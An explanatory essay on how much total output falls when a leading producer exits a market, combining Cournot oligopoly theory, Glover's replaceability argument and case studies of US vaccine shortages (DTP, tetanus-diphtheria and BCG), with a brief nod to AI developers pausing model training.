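# When a Leading Producer's Exit Shrinks Total Output

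## What it means for an exit to shrink total output

When a large producer stops making a product, the lost supply may disappear, or rivals may replace it. The United States ran short of adult tetanus vaccine in 2001 after one of its two manufacturers stopped production, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Deferral of Routine Booster Doses of Tetanus and Diphtheria Toxoids* (2001). When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients moved to other auditors. The General Accounting Office (GAO 2003) traced 1,085 of them to new firms by the end of 2002.

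A regulator deciding whether to close a plant needs to know whether total output would fall, as does a company deciding whether to give up a product it considers harmful. The same question comes up about the few companies that train the most capable AI models, because people who oppose a pause by one of them often argue that the others would carry on.

### Exit, replacement share, shrinkage and relocation

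An exit occurs when a producer stops making a product, either for good or for a stated time. The producer may choose to stop, or a court, a regulator or an accident may force it to. Total output is what all producers together supply. Relocation is the part of the departed producer's output that moves to others, and shrinkage is the part that disappears. The replacement share is the fraction of the departed producer's output that others have replaced by a given date.

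Take a market of 100 units a year in which one firm makes 40. The firm leaves, and the others raise their output from 60 units to 90. Relocation is 30 units and shrinkage is 10. The replacement share is 30/40, or 75%, and total output falls by 10%. In general:

fall in total output = departed firm's market share × (1 − replacement share)

which here gives 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. With the same replacement share, the exit of a firm with 4% of the market would cut total output by only 1%.

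To replace 75% of the lost output, the remaining firms had to grow by half. To replace all 40 units, they would have had to grow by two thirds. The growth needed for full replacement rises steeply with the size of the firm that leaves. It is about 11% if that firm had a tenth of the market, 100% if it had half, and 400% if it had four fifths.

Rivals often grow even when no firm leaves, so only the growth caused by the exit counts as replacement. Suppose the market produced 100 units last year and would have produced 110 this year, with the departing firm making 44 and the others 66. If the others now make 90, the exit has led them to make only 24 extra units. The replacement share is 24/44, or about 55%. Output is 10% lower than last year but 18% lower than it would have been without the exit. In a fast-growing industry, total output can rise after an exit and still be lower than it would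 have been otherwise. Estimating what output would have been without the exit always involves some guesswork, and published before-and-after figures usually leave that estimate out.

### The date of measurement

Rivals take time to replace the lost output. In the simple example without background growth, suppose they have a little idle capacity at first, add machines and shifts after six months, and open a new factory after two years.

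| Time since the exit | Output added by rivals (units a year) | Replacement share | Total output (units a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 10 | 25% | 70 |
| Six months to two years | 30 | 75% | 90 |
| After two years | 40 | 100% | 100 |

An observer could correctly measure a collapse in output after three months and no effect after three years. Even once output has recovered, buyers will have gone without 30 units, or nine months of the departed firm's production, and the new factory does not make up that loss. How much the loss matters depends on the product, since a routine tetanus booster can usually wait a year but an anaesthetic for tomorrow's operation cannot.

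The tetanus figures follow this pattern. CDC's *Resumption of Routine Schedule for Tetanus and Diphtheria Toxoids* reported that the amount of vaccine distributed nationally had fallen by 40% during 2001–2002, and told doctors that they could return to the normal schedule.

### What to count

Output is easiest to count in units such as doses, tonnes or aircraft, but buyers mostly want the service that the units provide. If an aircraft maker stops deliveries, airlines can keep older planes flying for longer, so the drop in deliveries overstates the loss of flights to passengers. Unit counts can also understate the loss, when rivals replace the missing units with the same number of worse ones.

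In some industries the output that matters most is improvement, such as faster chips or more capable software. Rivals may replace every unit the departed firm sold, but the next generation may still arrive later than it would have. This loss is easier to measure as a delay than as a percentage. If the departed firm would have reached some level of performance in January and its nearest rival reaches it in July, the exit has delayed that performance by six months. The delay can be no longer than the departed firm's lead, as long as the rival's pace does not change.

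A leader's exit may well change its rivals' pace. A rival that has been copying the leader slows down once there is nothing new to copy, while one that hires the leader's engineers speeds up. Released inputs are the staff, machines or computing power that an exit frees for others to use, and they can make the exit benefit competitors.

### Lower output, higher prices and shortages

A fall in output is different from a shortage, which economists define as unmet demand at the going price, though people often treat the two as one thing. In the earlier example, 90 units are left in a market where buyers wanted 100 at the old price. If the price can rise, it goes up until the least eager buyers drop out and everyone still willing to pay can buy, so output has shrunk without a shortage. If a contract or regulation holds the price down, buyers still want 100 units and there is a shortage of ten.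 The replacement share at that moment is 75% either way, but it may differ later because a higher price gives rivals a reason to expand.

Prices can also rise for reasons that have little to do with lost output. In a later study of the audit market, GAO found that fees had risen significantly, and market participants attributed this to broader accounting and auditing requirements and higher staff costs.

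The price of tetanus vaccine rose as the quantity fell, which makes the two effects hard to separate. CDC reported in 2001 that Aventis Pasteur, the remaining nationwide supplier, was shipping limited quantities. The company had also quadrupled its price, and California could buy only a third of its normal supply, according to California Healthline's *Tetanus/Diptheria Vaccine Shortage Causes Immunization Program Cuts*. That two-thirds cut is much deeper than the 40% national fall, presumably because it reflects the state's budget as well as the amount of vaccine available. California's figure is therefore a poor guide to how far total output fell.

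### "If we stop, others will do it"

People who make something that others object to often argue that stopping would be pointless because someone else would step in. This replaceability argument depends on the factual claim that the replacement share will be close to 100%, soon enough to matter, for the kind of output that people object to. When the product is a good one, the same claim serves as reassurance. When Wyeth stopped making tetanus vaccine, it said that there were "sufficient" manufacturers. Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Health Officials Concerned About Vaccine Shortage* (2001) pointed out that there was only one other.

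Under US export rules, a company that cannot get a licence on national security grounds may object that the buyer can get the item elsewhere, and it should support this with evidence such as foreign production figures, catalogues or eyewitness statements. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, sets out the criteria in its *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. Officials check that the country can in fact get the item, that the source is outside the United States, that enough of it is available to make the American control ineffective, and that its quality is comparable in such things as function, performance and service life.

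The firm should also state how far the foreign item depends on American technology and parts. This dependence matters in any industry, because a rival that relies on the departed producer's components cannot replace it for long. Even if the firm proves its case, the President can keep the control in place, but must then negotiate with the foreign suppliers' governments to close off the alternative source and so lower the replacement share.

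The classic philosophical discussion is a 1975 paper by Jonathan Glover of Oxford, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which the journal *Etyka* republished in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). Glover's main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but adds, rightly, that someone else will take the job otherwise. Glover notes that a hired killer could use the same defence, since somebody will always be willing to do that work, and few of us would take it seriously. The argument is still hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

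Glover grants the scientist's premise that someone else would do the work, but argues that this does not show that the total consequences of taking the job are no worse than those of refusing it. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, while the next candidate may not care whether research is useful. A refusal on principle may also shift colleagues' opinions a little, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. But Glover does not think these side effects always outweigh the reasons to take the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better, on balance, to take it.

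Glover calls side effects that feed on themselves "spirals". In a run on a currency, for example, each person who stops buying it lowers the confidence of the rest. Glover does not discuss firms, but the idea applies to them too. One producer's departure might persuade a second to leave, and then the others' output would fall and the replacement share would go below zero. Glover admits that we usually cannot tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will run, so anyone who uses one to justify an exit is relying on something very hard to forecast.

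Glover also distinguishes making no difference from making little difference, which matters when replacement is only partial. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later, after some moral doubts, they return and each take a single bean from every one of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, but the bowls are just as empty as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the whole harm, a rule called the principle of divisibility in *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's class notes on the paper. By the same reasoning, a loss of ten units is no smaller when it is spread over thousands of buyers. Similarly, the Bureau of Industry and Security does not allow a company to use the licence procedure to supply a country bit by bit with amounts that together would defeat the control.

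Some people would refuse the weapons job whatever the replacement share. Glover calls their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. He suspects it of putting keeping one's own hands clean above the interests of the people who suffer as a result. Bernard Williams, another philosopher, thought that a person's own part in bringing about an outcome deserves more weight than Glover gave it. Measuring output can't settle their disagreement, but it can test the premise that Glover granted the scientist.

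### Conditions that should decide the result

Six features of an industry ought to tell us in advance whether others will replace a departed producer.

- Concentration is the share of total output that comes from the few largest firms. GAO speaks of a tight oligopoly when four firms hold over 60% of the market. The bigger the departed firm was, the more the rest must grow, and with few rivals left each may prefer a higher price to a larger volume. (Formal models of oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each one's choices affect the others, make this precise.)
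- Entry barriers are whatever keeps new firms out of a profitable market, such as patents, licences, reputation or the need for technical expertise. Where they are high, only the existing rivals can fill the gap.
- Capital cost is what a producer must spend on plant before it can sell anything. The higher it is, the surer a rival must be that the gap will last, so an exit for a stated time should draw in less new investment than a permanent one.
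- Spare capacity is the distance between what rivals now make and their capacity limit, the most they can make with the plant they have. With enough of it, replacement can begin almost at once.
- Know-how is practical knowledge that is hard to copy from documents. If it leaves with the staff and they join a rival, it speeds replacement. If it is lost when a team breaks up, the others have to learn it again.
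- Lead time runs from the decision to add supply to the first usable output. It sets the earliest date at which new supply can arrive, and for tetanus vaccine it was 11 months.

Concentration and entry barriers, which competition authorities usually measure, are not enough to predict whether an exit will shrink total output. GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), which traced Andersen's clients, found that the four remaining large firms audited 99% of all public company sales and that smaller firms faced significant barriers to entry. Those two conditions alone would have wrongly suggested that Andersen's collapse would leave companies without auditors.

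## What oligopoly theory predicts when one firm leaves

When a firm leaves a market with few sellers, each remaining firm has to decide how far to expand. Producing more increases a firm's sales but lowers the price of everything it already sells, by an amount that depends on what the other firms do. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published the standard model of this situation, which is also the oldest, in 1838. In his model, each firm chooses its quantity given the quantities of the others, and the price settles where buyers will take everything on offer.

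### How much the remaining firms replace

Suppose the price falls in a straight line as total output rises:

P = a − bQ

P is the price and Q is total output. At the price a nobody buys anything, and b is the amount by which each extra unit lowers the price. A firm that makes q units at a constant cost of c each earns P − c on one more unit, but loses b on each of the q units it was already selling. It stops expanding when the gain and the loss are equal:

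P − c = bq

The market is in equilibrium when this holds for every firm at once, so that none would gain by changing its quantity alone.

It follows that when the price rises by some amount, each firm adds that amount divided by b. Now let one of n firms leave, and call its output q_L. Total output falls by ΔQ, so the price rises by bΔQ, and each of the n − 1 remaining firms adds bΔQ/b, which is simply ΔQ. The fall in the total is the departed firm's output less what the others add:

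ΔQ = q_L − (n − 1)ΔQ

which gives

ΔQ = q_L / n

So the replacement share is 1 − 1/n, which does not depend on the departed firm's market share. That market share still affects how much buyers lose overall, as the table shows for a firm with half the market.

| Firms before the exit | Replacement share | Fall in total output if the departed firm had half the market |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
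| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 5 | 80% | 10% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% |

Under the assumption of constant unit costs, a leader with half the market is no harder to replace, unit for unit, than a firm with a tenth of it, because a rival can double its output without paying more per unit.

Take a market with a = 100 and b = 1, in which the leader's unit cost is 10 and each of two rivals has a unit cost of 30. The three firms' rules add up to Q = 3P − 70, and since P = 100 − Q, total output is 57.5 and the price is 42.5. The leader makes 32.5 units and each rival makes 12.5. After the leader leaves, the two rivals' rules add up to Q = 2P − 60, so total output is 46.7, the price is 53.3, and each rival makes 23.3 units. Together the rivals replace two thirds of the leader's output, and total output falls by 19%.

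The rivals are physically able to replace the rest of the leader's output. Another unit would cost a rival 30 to make and would sell for about 53, but it would also lower the price of the 23.3 units that the rival already sells. Each rival's profit rises from 156 to 544 when the leader leaves, partly because the rivals limit their output.

The 1/n rule counts only firms that produce both before and after the exit. A firm with a unit cost of 45 would produce nothing while the price is 42.5 but would start producing after the leader exits. Total output would then settle at 48.8 instead of 46.7, and the replacement share would rise from 67% to 73%.

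The same arithmetic applies when a firm disappears by merger. *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) treats a merger as an exogenous change, after which the merged firm competes as a single Cournot player. If unit costs are constant and equal, a merger of two firms has the same effect on the market as closing one of them. The other firms expand, so a merger can lower the merging firms' joint profits. With five identical firms and linear demand, a merger of three lowers their joint profits and a merger of four leaves them unchanged.

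The fall in output also depends on whether the leader closes its plant or sells it. If one of the rivals in the example buys the plant and runs it at a cost of 10, the market has one firm with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 30. Output is then 53.3, a fall of only 4.2 units, because the effect is the same as if the buyer's old business had left the market.

Partial replacement does not depend on straight-line demand. Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2009), in *Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry*, work with each firm's "inclusive best reply", the quantity it would choose if it knew the market total. In the example this is 90 − Q for the leader and 70 − Q for each rival, and in equilibrium the replies add up to the total. Without one firm's reply, the rest add up to less than the old total, so the total falls. As it falls, the remaining firms' replies rise, which closes part of the gap.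 Anderson and colleagues use this argument for mergers, but it also applies to exits. It requires that a firm never respond to its rivals' expansion by cutting its own output by more than they added.

### Capacity limits and the price

Suppose now that each rival can make at most 15 units. Before the exit each makes only 12.5, so the limit has no effect and no one could detect it from prices and sales. After the exit both rivals produce at capacity, and total output is 30. They have replaced 5 of the leader's 32.5 units, or 15%, and the price has risen from 42.5 to 70.

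Each rival earns 600 under the capacity limit, more than the 544 it would earn if both could expand freely. Together they are better off staying small, but each would gain by adding capacity on its own. An extra unit sells for 70, costs 30 to make and reduces revenue from the firm's other sales by 15, so the capacity to make it is worth 25 a year. If capacity costs 10 a year per unit, each rival expands to 20 and total output recovers to 40.

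Suppose instead that a unit of capacity has a one-time cost of 60. It pays for itself only if the leader stays away for about two and a half years. Once the leader returns, each rival wants to make 12.5 units again and the new capacity stands idle.

A price ceiling has opposite effects depending on whether rivals can expand output. Suppose a regulator holds the price at 42.5. If the two rivals have no capacity limit, they can no longer raise the price by holding back output, so they make the 57.5 units buyers want and completely replace the leader. If each can make only 15 units, output is 30, with or without the ceiling, but buyers now want 57.5, so there is a shortage. An extra unit of capacity is then worth 12.5 a year, half its value without the ceiling, so the shortage is likely to last longer.

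Firms in Cournot's model choose quantities, while most real firms set prices and sell what they can. This difference can change the answer completely. If the firms in the example compete on price and have unlimited capacity, the leader charges just under 30 and sells about 70 units, while its rivals sell nothing. When the leader exits, the two rivals undercut each other until the price is 30 and buyers again take 70 units, so the replacement share is 100%.

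*Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) shows how firms that set prices can still reach the Cournot outcome. In the model, two firms with the same costs first build capacity and then compete on price. A firm with a small plant has little reason to undercut its rival, since it could not serve the extra customers, and both firms know that large plants would lead to a price war. Each therefore builds exactly enough capacity to produce its Cournot quantity. This makes the Cournot model a reasonable guide to industries where plants take years to build but prices can change quickly.

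The result depends on the two firms having the same costs. *Capacity-Constrained Price Competition when Unit Costs Differ* (Deneckere and Kovenock, 1988) shows that it can fail otherwise, because a low-cost firm often does better by building a large plant and pricing its competitor out of the market. In the example, the 57.5 units before the exit are therefore less certain than the 46.7 after it, when only the two equal-cost rivals remain. A leader that had priced its rivals out would also leave behind firms with little or no plant, which would have to replace its output almost from scratch.

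Something similar happens in rental markets, where spare capacity means empty rooms or idle vehicles. When occupancy is high and one firm raises its price, rivals can pick up only a little of the business it loses, according to *Capacity-Constrained Competition In Rental Markets*. The paper models a price increase rather than an exit, but the customers of a firm that closed would face the same shortage of spare capacity.

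All this assumes identical products. When products differ, how much of the lost output rivals replace depends on the second choices of the departed firm's customers. A common simplification, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the ratio of buyers choosing any two options, including buying nothing, does not depend on what else is on offer. Suppose that of every 100 potential buyers, 50 choose the leader, 30 choose a rival and 20 buy nothing. If prices do not change when the leader exits, its customers split 30 to 20, so rivals win 60% of them. The rivals will then probably raise their prices and lose a few customers. Real customers may well not divide in this ratio, and the departed firm's customers may dislike the alternatives more than other buyers do. Nocke and Schutz (2025), in *An Aggregative Games Approach to Merger Analysis in Multiproduct‐Firm Oligopoly*, call it an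 open question how far merger results for identical products carry over to more realistic price competition, and the same doubt applies to exits.

### Entry by new firms

In this version of the model, firms again choose quantities, but they have no capacity limits. Any firm can enter by paying a fixed cost of 150 a year and then produce at a unit cost of 30. Nobody enters while the leader is there, because a fourth firm would sell 10 units at a price of 40 and earn only 100 before the fixed cost. After the leader exits, each entrant would earn 306 before the fixed cost if one firm entered, 196 if two did, and 136 if three did, so two firms enter. All four firms then make 14 units each, for a total output of 56. The existing rivals and the entrants together replace 31 of the leader's 32.5 units, or 95%.

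The recovery is nearly complete because, in a Cournot market with identical products, an entrant's profit depends only on its own costs and the market total. Firms keep entering until the total is so large that the next one could not cover its fixed cost. The entrants' costs alone determine that total, which is 57.75 here. Anderson and colleagues prove that it stays the same whatever happens to the large firms, and they note that the proof extends to a large firm that is inactive in one of the two situations being compared. Only the number of small firms changes. If fractions of a firm were possible, the example would have 2.1 small firms with the leader and 4.7 without it.

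Since the number of firms must be whole, total output can fall short of 57.75, but by no more than the 12.25 units one entrant would make at that point. A later version of the paper, *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory* (2019), avoids this problem by replacing the entrants with a fringe of very many tiny firms, and total output is again unchanged.

This theorem is the best theoretical support for the argument that "if we stop, others will do it". A company that gives up a harmful product in such a market reduces the harm for a while, but not in the long run. If the product is useful, buyers lose nothing in the long run, and society loses the leader's profit, about 1,040 a year in the example. The leader earned that profit by making units for 10 that now cost other firms 30 plus the expense of setting up.

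The theorem assumes a supply of identical entrants, which is the assumption most likely to fail in industries with a few leading producers. If the second newcomer faces a fixed cost of 250 instead of 150, perhaps because it has no licence yet, it stays out. Three firms then make 52.5 units in total, and the replacement share is 85%. More generally, Anderson and colleagues show that when entry costs differ, a more aggressive large firm permanently raises total output. A leader's exit would then permanently lower it.

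Entrants must also be active both before and after the exit, and buyers' demand must not depend on their income. If demand does depend on income, the loss of a profitable firm makes its owners poorer, so they buy less and the total falls somewhat, though probably not by much in a single industry. The theorem also covers research races, where the total is the rate of innovation.

The order in which firms move can also matter. Suppose plant accounts for half of the rivals' unit cost of 30, and they expand to 23.3 units each before any newcomer arrives. Having paid for the plant, they will keep it running. A newcomer would then sell 11.7 units at a price of 41.7 and earn 136, less than its fixed cost, so it stays away and total output remains at 46.7. If the existing firms had responded more slowly, output would have reached 56.

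### When fewer firms make more

In every case so far, the remaining firms replaced at most all of the lost output. Amir and Lambson (2000), in *On the Effects of Entry in Cournot Markets*, showed that identical firms can replace more than that if the cost of making one more unit falls faster than the market price as a firm expands. Each firm then responds to a cut in its rivals' output by raising its own by more than the cut, which Anderson and colleagues ruled out.

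This case uses the same demand as the example, with three identical firms whose marginal cost starts at 70 and falls by 1.5 with each unit. In equilibrium each firm makes 12 units, so the total is 36 and the price is 64. When one firm leaves, the other two make 20 each. The total rises to 40 and the price falls to 60, because average cost has dropped from 61 to 55. The two remaining firms add 16 units, compared with the 12 lost, so the replacement share is 133%.

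This equilibrium is unstable, however. If one of the two firms makes one unit more than its equilibrium output, the other's best response is to make two fewer. The first then adds four, and so on until one firm has the whole market. An industry with costs like these would probably have had one giant to begin with, rather than three equal firms. If the giant closes, its customers and its scale pass to whichever small firm wins the market, but that firm has to start at the expensive end of the cost curve.

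With milder scale economies, which are far more common, total output still falls when a firm leaves, but the remaining firms replace more of the lost output than they would if costs were constant. If marginal cost starts at 70 and falls by 0.5 with each unit, three firms make 25.7 units in total and two firms make 24. The two remaining firms replace 80% of the lost output, compared with 67% when costs are constant.

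### When firms share a scarce input

In some industries, all the producers draw on the same limited resource, such as a rare metal, specialist staff or, for AI developers, computing power. The supply of that resource then limits total output, and a producer that leaves frees some of it for the others.

Suppose there are 100 units of the input. The leader uses 40 of them and gets 1.2 units of product from each, while its rivals use 60 and get 1.0 from each. Total output is 48 + 60 = 108. If the leader leaves and the rivals take over its 40 units, they make 100 units of product. Total output falls by only about 7%, although the leader had 44% of the market.

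When rivals take up all of the released input, the replacement share is their productivity divided by the leader's, here 1.0/1.2 or 83%. It no longer depends on the number of rivals or the leader's size. Rivals also don't need a higher price to expand, because the input itself becomes easier to get. If the leader's engineers move with the input, rivals may learn to use all their input more productively, and an 8% improvement would return total output to 108.

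Rivals may not be able to use the input the leader released, though. A machine built for one firm's process may not suit any other firm's, and staff may retire or move to another industry. If rivals can use only half of the input, total output is 80 and the replacement share is 42%.

The remaining firms may also be able to use the input and choose not to. Suppose the price is 170 − Q, all other costs are zero, and there is only one rival. While both firms are in the market, each uses all its input. Once the rival is alone with 100 units of input, it earns the most by selling 85 units and leaving 15 units of input idle, so it replaces only 52% of the leader's output.

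Eső, Nocke and White (2010), in *Competition for scarce resources*, find that hoarding of this kind can arise from ordinary bidding for capacity. In their model, equally productive firms end up the same size only if capacity is scarce enough. Otherwise one large firm buys more capacity than it needs and a fringe of small firms has too little. An exit makes capacity less scarce for the remaining firms, so it could lead to this outcome.

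The wish to keep inputs from competitors can also increase output. *Competitive foreclosure* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2017) models firms that compete for inputs from suppliers with limited capacity. These firms drive up the input price and buy more in total than they would if they took that price as given, which partly offsets the usual tendency of oligopolists to produce too little. Which effect is larger in a given industry probably depends on whether the remaining firms still have to outbid each other, so an exit that leaves a single buyer is the most worrying case.

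### Delay, uncertainty and learning

The models compare a market before an exit with the market after everyone has adjusted, so they leave out what buyers lose during the adjustment. If the rivals take a year to raise output from 15 units each to 23.3, and new firms take three years to enter, that loss is about a year and a half of the leader's production.

Besides construction, firms' inability to coordinate also causes delay. In *Entry and exit*, Kultti and Ylä-Nikkilä (2025) take a Cournot market with two firms and lower the fixed cost until there is room for five. They then let 22 firms decide independently whether to be in the market, each entering with the same probability. If too many enter, they all lose money, and if too few enter, there is still profit to be made. In either case, all 22 choose again in the next period. Reaching exactly five firms takes five periods on average, and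 the market has too few firms for 58% of that time. With 42 potential firms, it takes slightly longer, 5.4 periods.

In that model, falling costs rather than an exit change the number of firms, but potential entrants face the same problem. Having many potential entrants therefore does not guarantee that one will quickly replace a firm that leaves. The length of a period in the model depends on the industry, and any time spent building adds to the delay.

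The example also assumes that rivals know the leader has gone for good, but real rivals seldom know this. Suppose again that a unit of capacity costs 60 and brings in 25 a year, that the product will sell for four more years, and that there is an even chance that the leader will return after one. A rival that builds now takes in 25 if the leader returns and 100 if it does not. The average is 62.5, which leaves a profit of 2.5. A rival that waits a year builds only if the leader has stayed away, and then takes in 75 for a profit of 15. Since there is an even chance of this, its average profit is 7.5. Waiting is therefore more profitable, and buyers get no new supply for at least a year. A rival that fears a competitor will build first has less reason to wait, so waiting is most attractive when only one rival is left.

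Costs also fall as firms learn, but the example holds the rivals' cost at 30 per unit. For total output to return to 57.5 without any new firms, the two rivals would have to get their unit cost down to 13.75. If their cost drops by 20% each time their cumulative output doubles, they would need about three and a half doublings. If each had made 12.5 units a year for ten years before the exit, this would take about half a century, even at their larger output after the exit. The rivals could lower their costs much faster by hiring the leader's engineers.

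Rivals that relied on copying the leader may even see their unit costs gradually rise after it leaves, as wages and materials become more expensive. If each rival's unit cost were 40, they would produce 40 units in total, down from 46.7.

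## Vaccine makers that left the US market

Vaccine makers resemble the two rivals in the earlier example, which could have sold more but had reached their capacity limit. A batch takes months to make, regulators must approve each plant, and few makers keep much spare capacity. Output here is measured in doses, and three exits since 1984 have left American doctors short of them. Whooping cough vaccine was scarce for about five months and tetanus boosters for about a year and a half. Doctors are still rationing a bladder cancer treatment fourteen years after Sanofi stopped supplying it.

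### Whooping cough vaccine, 1984–85

In early 1984 three companies, Wyeth, Connaught and Lederle, sold the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), known as DTP, to American doctors. Parents were suing the makers over brain damage they blamed on the pertussis component. By December Wyeth and Connaught had stopped distributing the vaccine, leaving only Lederle, according to CDC's *Diphtheria-Tetanus-Pertussis Vaccine Shortage*.

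Lederle was already raising production and enlarging its plant, and officials who followed its schedules expected it to make enough. Then several of its lots (batches tested and released as one unit) failed the company's release tests. DTP takes several months to make and test, so no new lots were likely before February 1985. The CDC warned that some areas might have no vaccine from January and the shortage might last most of the year. Lots had presumably failed before, but other sellers had been able to cover the gap.

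Doctors could stretch the supply by giving smaller doses or fewer of them. CDC advised against smaller doses because nobody could predict how well they would protect a child. Children normally got five doses, at 2, 4, 6 and 18 months and again between the ages of 4 and 6. The first three protect 70–90% of children against whooping cough. Babies were in the most danger and made up 51% of the 2,463 cases reported in 1983. CDC therefore told doctors to postpone the fourth and fifth doses, which would cut use by up to two fifths.

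CDC's second notice titled *Diphtheria-Tetanus-Pertussis Vaccine Shortage*, from February 1985, reported a survey of 583 doctors in eight states. Only about half were postponing the two doses, and a third had had trouble getting vaccine. State health departments held 2.3 months' supply on average, but 18 states had a month's supply or less. On 12 February Lederle released a single lot of 525,000 doses and divided it among five regional depots.

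The shortage ended sooner than CDC had feared. On 25 April Connaught resumed full distribution, with 2.2 million doses ready to ship, and CDC's *Reinstatement of Regular Diphtheria-Tetanus-Pertussis Vaccine Schedule* advised doctors to return to five doses and recall the children who had missed some. Lederle had also been selling vaccine made by Wyeth since November 1984, so vaccine from Wyeth's plant still reached doctors after Wyeth stopped selling DTP under its own name. Connaught must also have been making vaccine over the winter to have 2.2 million doses ready in April. Supply recovered within months because neither Wyeth nor Connaught had dismantled its production.

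### Tetanus-diphtheria vaccine, 2000–02

Wyeth and Aventis Pasteur supplied nearly all the tetanus-diphtheria booster (Td) for American adults and adolescents. The University of Massachusetts made a small amount, mostly for local use. A Td shortage began before either company left the market. In November 2000, CDC's *Shortage of Tetanus and Diphtheria Toxoids* reported that Wyeth had released fewer lots than usual and that maintenance at Aventis's plant had taken longer than planned. Doctors had received only about half the usual number of doses that year, but officials expected normal supply early in 2001.

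On 10 January 2001 Wyeth announced that it had stopped making all products containing tetanus toxoid. Officials now expected the shortage to last another 12 to 18 months, according to CDC's *Update on the Supply of Tetanus and Diphtheria Toxoids*. Aventis hoped to meet all national demand by early 2002, but the shortage ended in June 2002, about 19 months after it began and 17 months after Wyeth's announcement, within the range officials had forecast.

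It is hard to say how much of the shortage Wyeth's exit caused. Wyeth told GAO that it had made about a quarter of the country's Td (*Childhood Vaccines*, 2002). National distribution fell 40%, more than Wyeth's exit alone could explain, so Aventis must also have been shipping less than before the shortage. A simple before-and-after calculation gives a replacement share of minus 60%, but this overstates the effect of the exit because Aventis's maintenance problem came first. Wyeth's normal share may also have been more than a quarter, because it had been releasing fewer lots before it left.

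In May 2001 CDC told doctors to postpone all routine Td boosters until 2002 and reserve the vaccine for people with wounds, travellers to countries with diphtheria, people who had never had three doses, and pregnant women whose last dose was more than ten years earlier. There was no good substitute, because plain tetanus vaccine was even scarcer and the children's versions are unsuitable for anyone over six. Aventis began taking orders directly and checking them against CDC's advice, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Aventis increases manufacturing capacity to address shortage of vaccines* (2001). Newswise's *Vaccine Shortages Affect Child Immunization Programs* reported that nearly 70% of immunisation managers suspended the rule that pupils must have a Td booster to enrol in school. Minnesota kept its rule suspended for the 2002–03 school year, after the shortage had officially ended.

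Wyeth's announcement also covered DTaP, a newer version of the childhood whooping cough vaccine, of which it had made 25–30%. A smaller maker, Baxter, had already stopped, so the number of major makers fell from four to two. In March 2001 CDC told doctors to postpone the fourth dose if they ran short, and this shortage also lasted until June 2002. In the Cournot model, two remaining firms would replace more of the lost output than one, but production limits at the plants seem to have mattered more here. One of the remaining makers was removing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, from its DTaP. It therefore had to fill single-dose vials instead of multi-dose ones, which by its own account cut output by 25%. A newly approved version of DTaP helped end the shortage.

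### BCG for bladder cancer since 2012

BCG is a weakened strain of a bacterium related to the one that causes tuberculosis. It is best known as a tuberculosis vaccine, but doctors also put it into the bladder through a catheter to provoke an immune response against early-stage cancer. Before 2012, American patients got it from Sanofi Pasteur, which made it in Toronto and sold it as TheraCys or ImmuCyst, and from Merck, whose product is called TICE.

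Sanofi's Toronto site flooded in October 2011. The next year the company halted distribution of its bladder product, ImmuCyst, which about 50 countries had licensed, according to Scrip's *After the flood*. Inspectors found mould in the sterile production areas. Health Canada's *Sanofi Toronto facility update regarding ImmuCyst* (2012) concluded that Canadian patients should still have the drug, provided both the company and the regulator tested each lot. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was stricter. According to RAPS (2016), a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA warned Sanofi that sterility could not be assured for any lot since 2000, when the plant had last validated its sterility test.

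A Sanofi spokeswoman expected BCG to return at the end of 2013, according to Fierce Pharma's *Mold may lead to Sanofi cancer drug shortage*. Regulators relicensed the plant in 2014, but the repairs had reduced its capacity, and Sanofi could not reliably supply every country, the company said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi Pasteur confirms plant problems prompted TheraCys decision* (2016). In November 2016 Sanofi, which had not supplied the United States since 2012, announced that it would end production permanently in mid-2017.

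Like Wyeth in 2001, Sanofi pointed to other manufacturers, in this case in the United States, Germany, Denmark, India and Japan. Only Merck, the American one, was licensed to sell BCG to American urologists.

Merck provided 30–40% of the US supply before 2012 and then roughly doubled its deliveries to the country, which took its plant to full capacity, according to Merck's *Addressing the global shortage of TICE BCG* (2026). If the whole market was originally 100 units, Merck went from 30–40 units to 60–80, so it replaced between 43% and 67% of what the others had made, and total US supply fell by 20–40%. This rough estimate relies on Merck's own account and leaves out any growth in demand, so the shortfall today may well be larger.

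Production problems at Merck's North Carolina plant tightened the supply of BCG in 2014 and 2015, BioPharma Dive reported. When Sanofi decided in 2016 to stop making BCG, a Merck spokeswoman said the company could meet the increased demand worldwide. By 2019 Merck was telling urologists that there was a global shortage. Its plant can make at most 600,000 to 870,000 vials a year for all countries, according to a Merck letter in *Information About the BCG Shortage*, published by the Bladder Cancer Advocacy Network, a patient group.

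In October 2020 Merck announced a second plant, meant to triple its capacity. It now puts the cost at more than $650 million, or at least $370 for each additional vial of yearly capacity. By the time of the announcement, Merck had been the only supplier for eight years. It had reason to wait while Sanofi was still trying to return, but it took almost four years to commit after Sanofi gave up, so uncertainty about its rival cannot explain the whole delay.

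The BCG shortage has forced urologists to choose whom to treat. In September 2020 the American Urological Association and other groups advised against giving BCG to low-risk patients, in a letter reproduced in AUA's *BCG Shortage Info* (2020). They recommended chemotherapy first for intermediate-risk patients. High-risk patients had priority for full-strength BCG, or for a half or a third of a dose if there was too little. Doctors were to limit follow-up treatment to one year and stop it when supplies ran out. They were also to offer surgery to remove the bladder to some of the highest-risk patients, if those patients were unwilling to risk trying other drugs.

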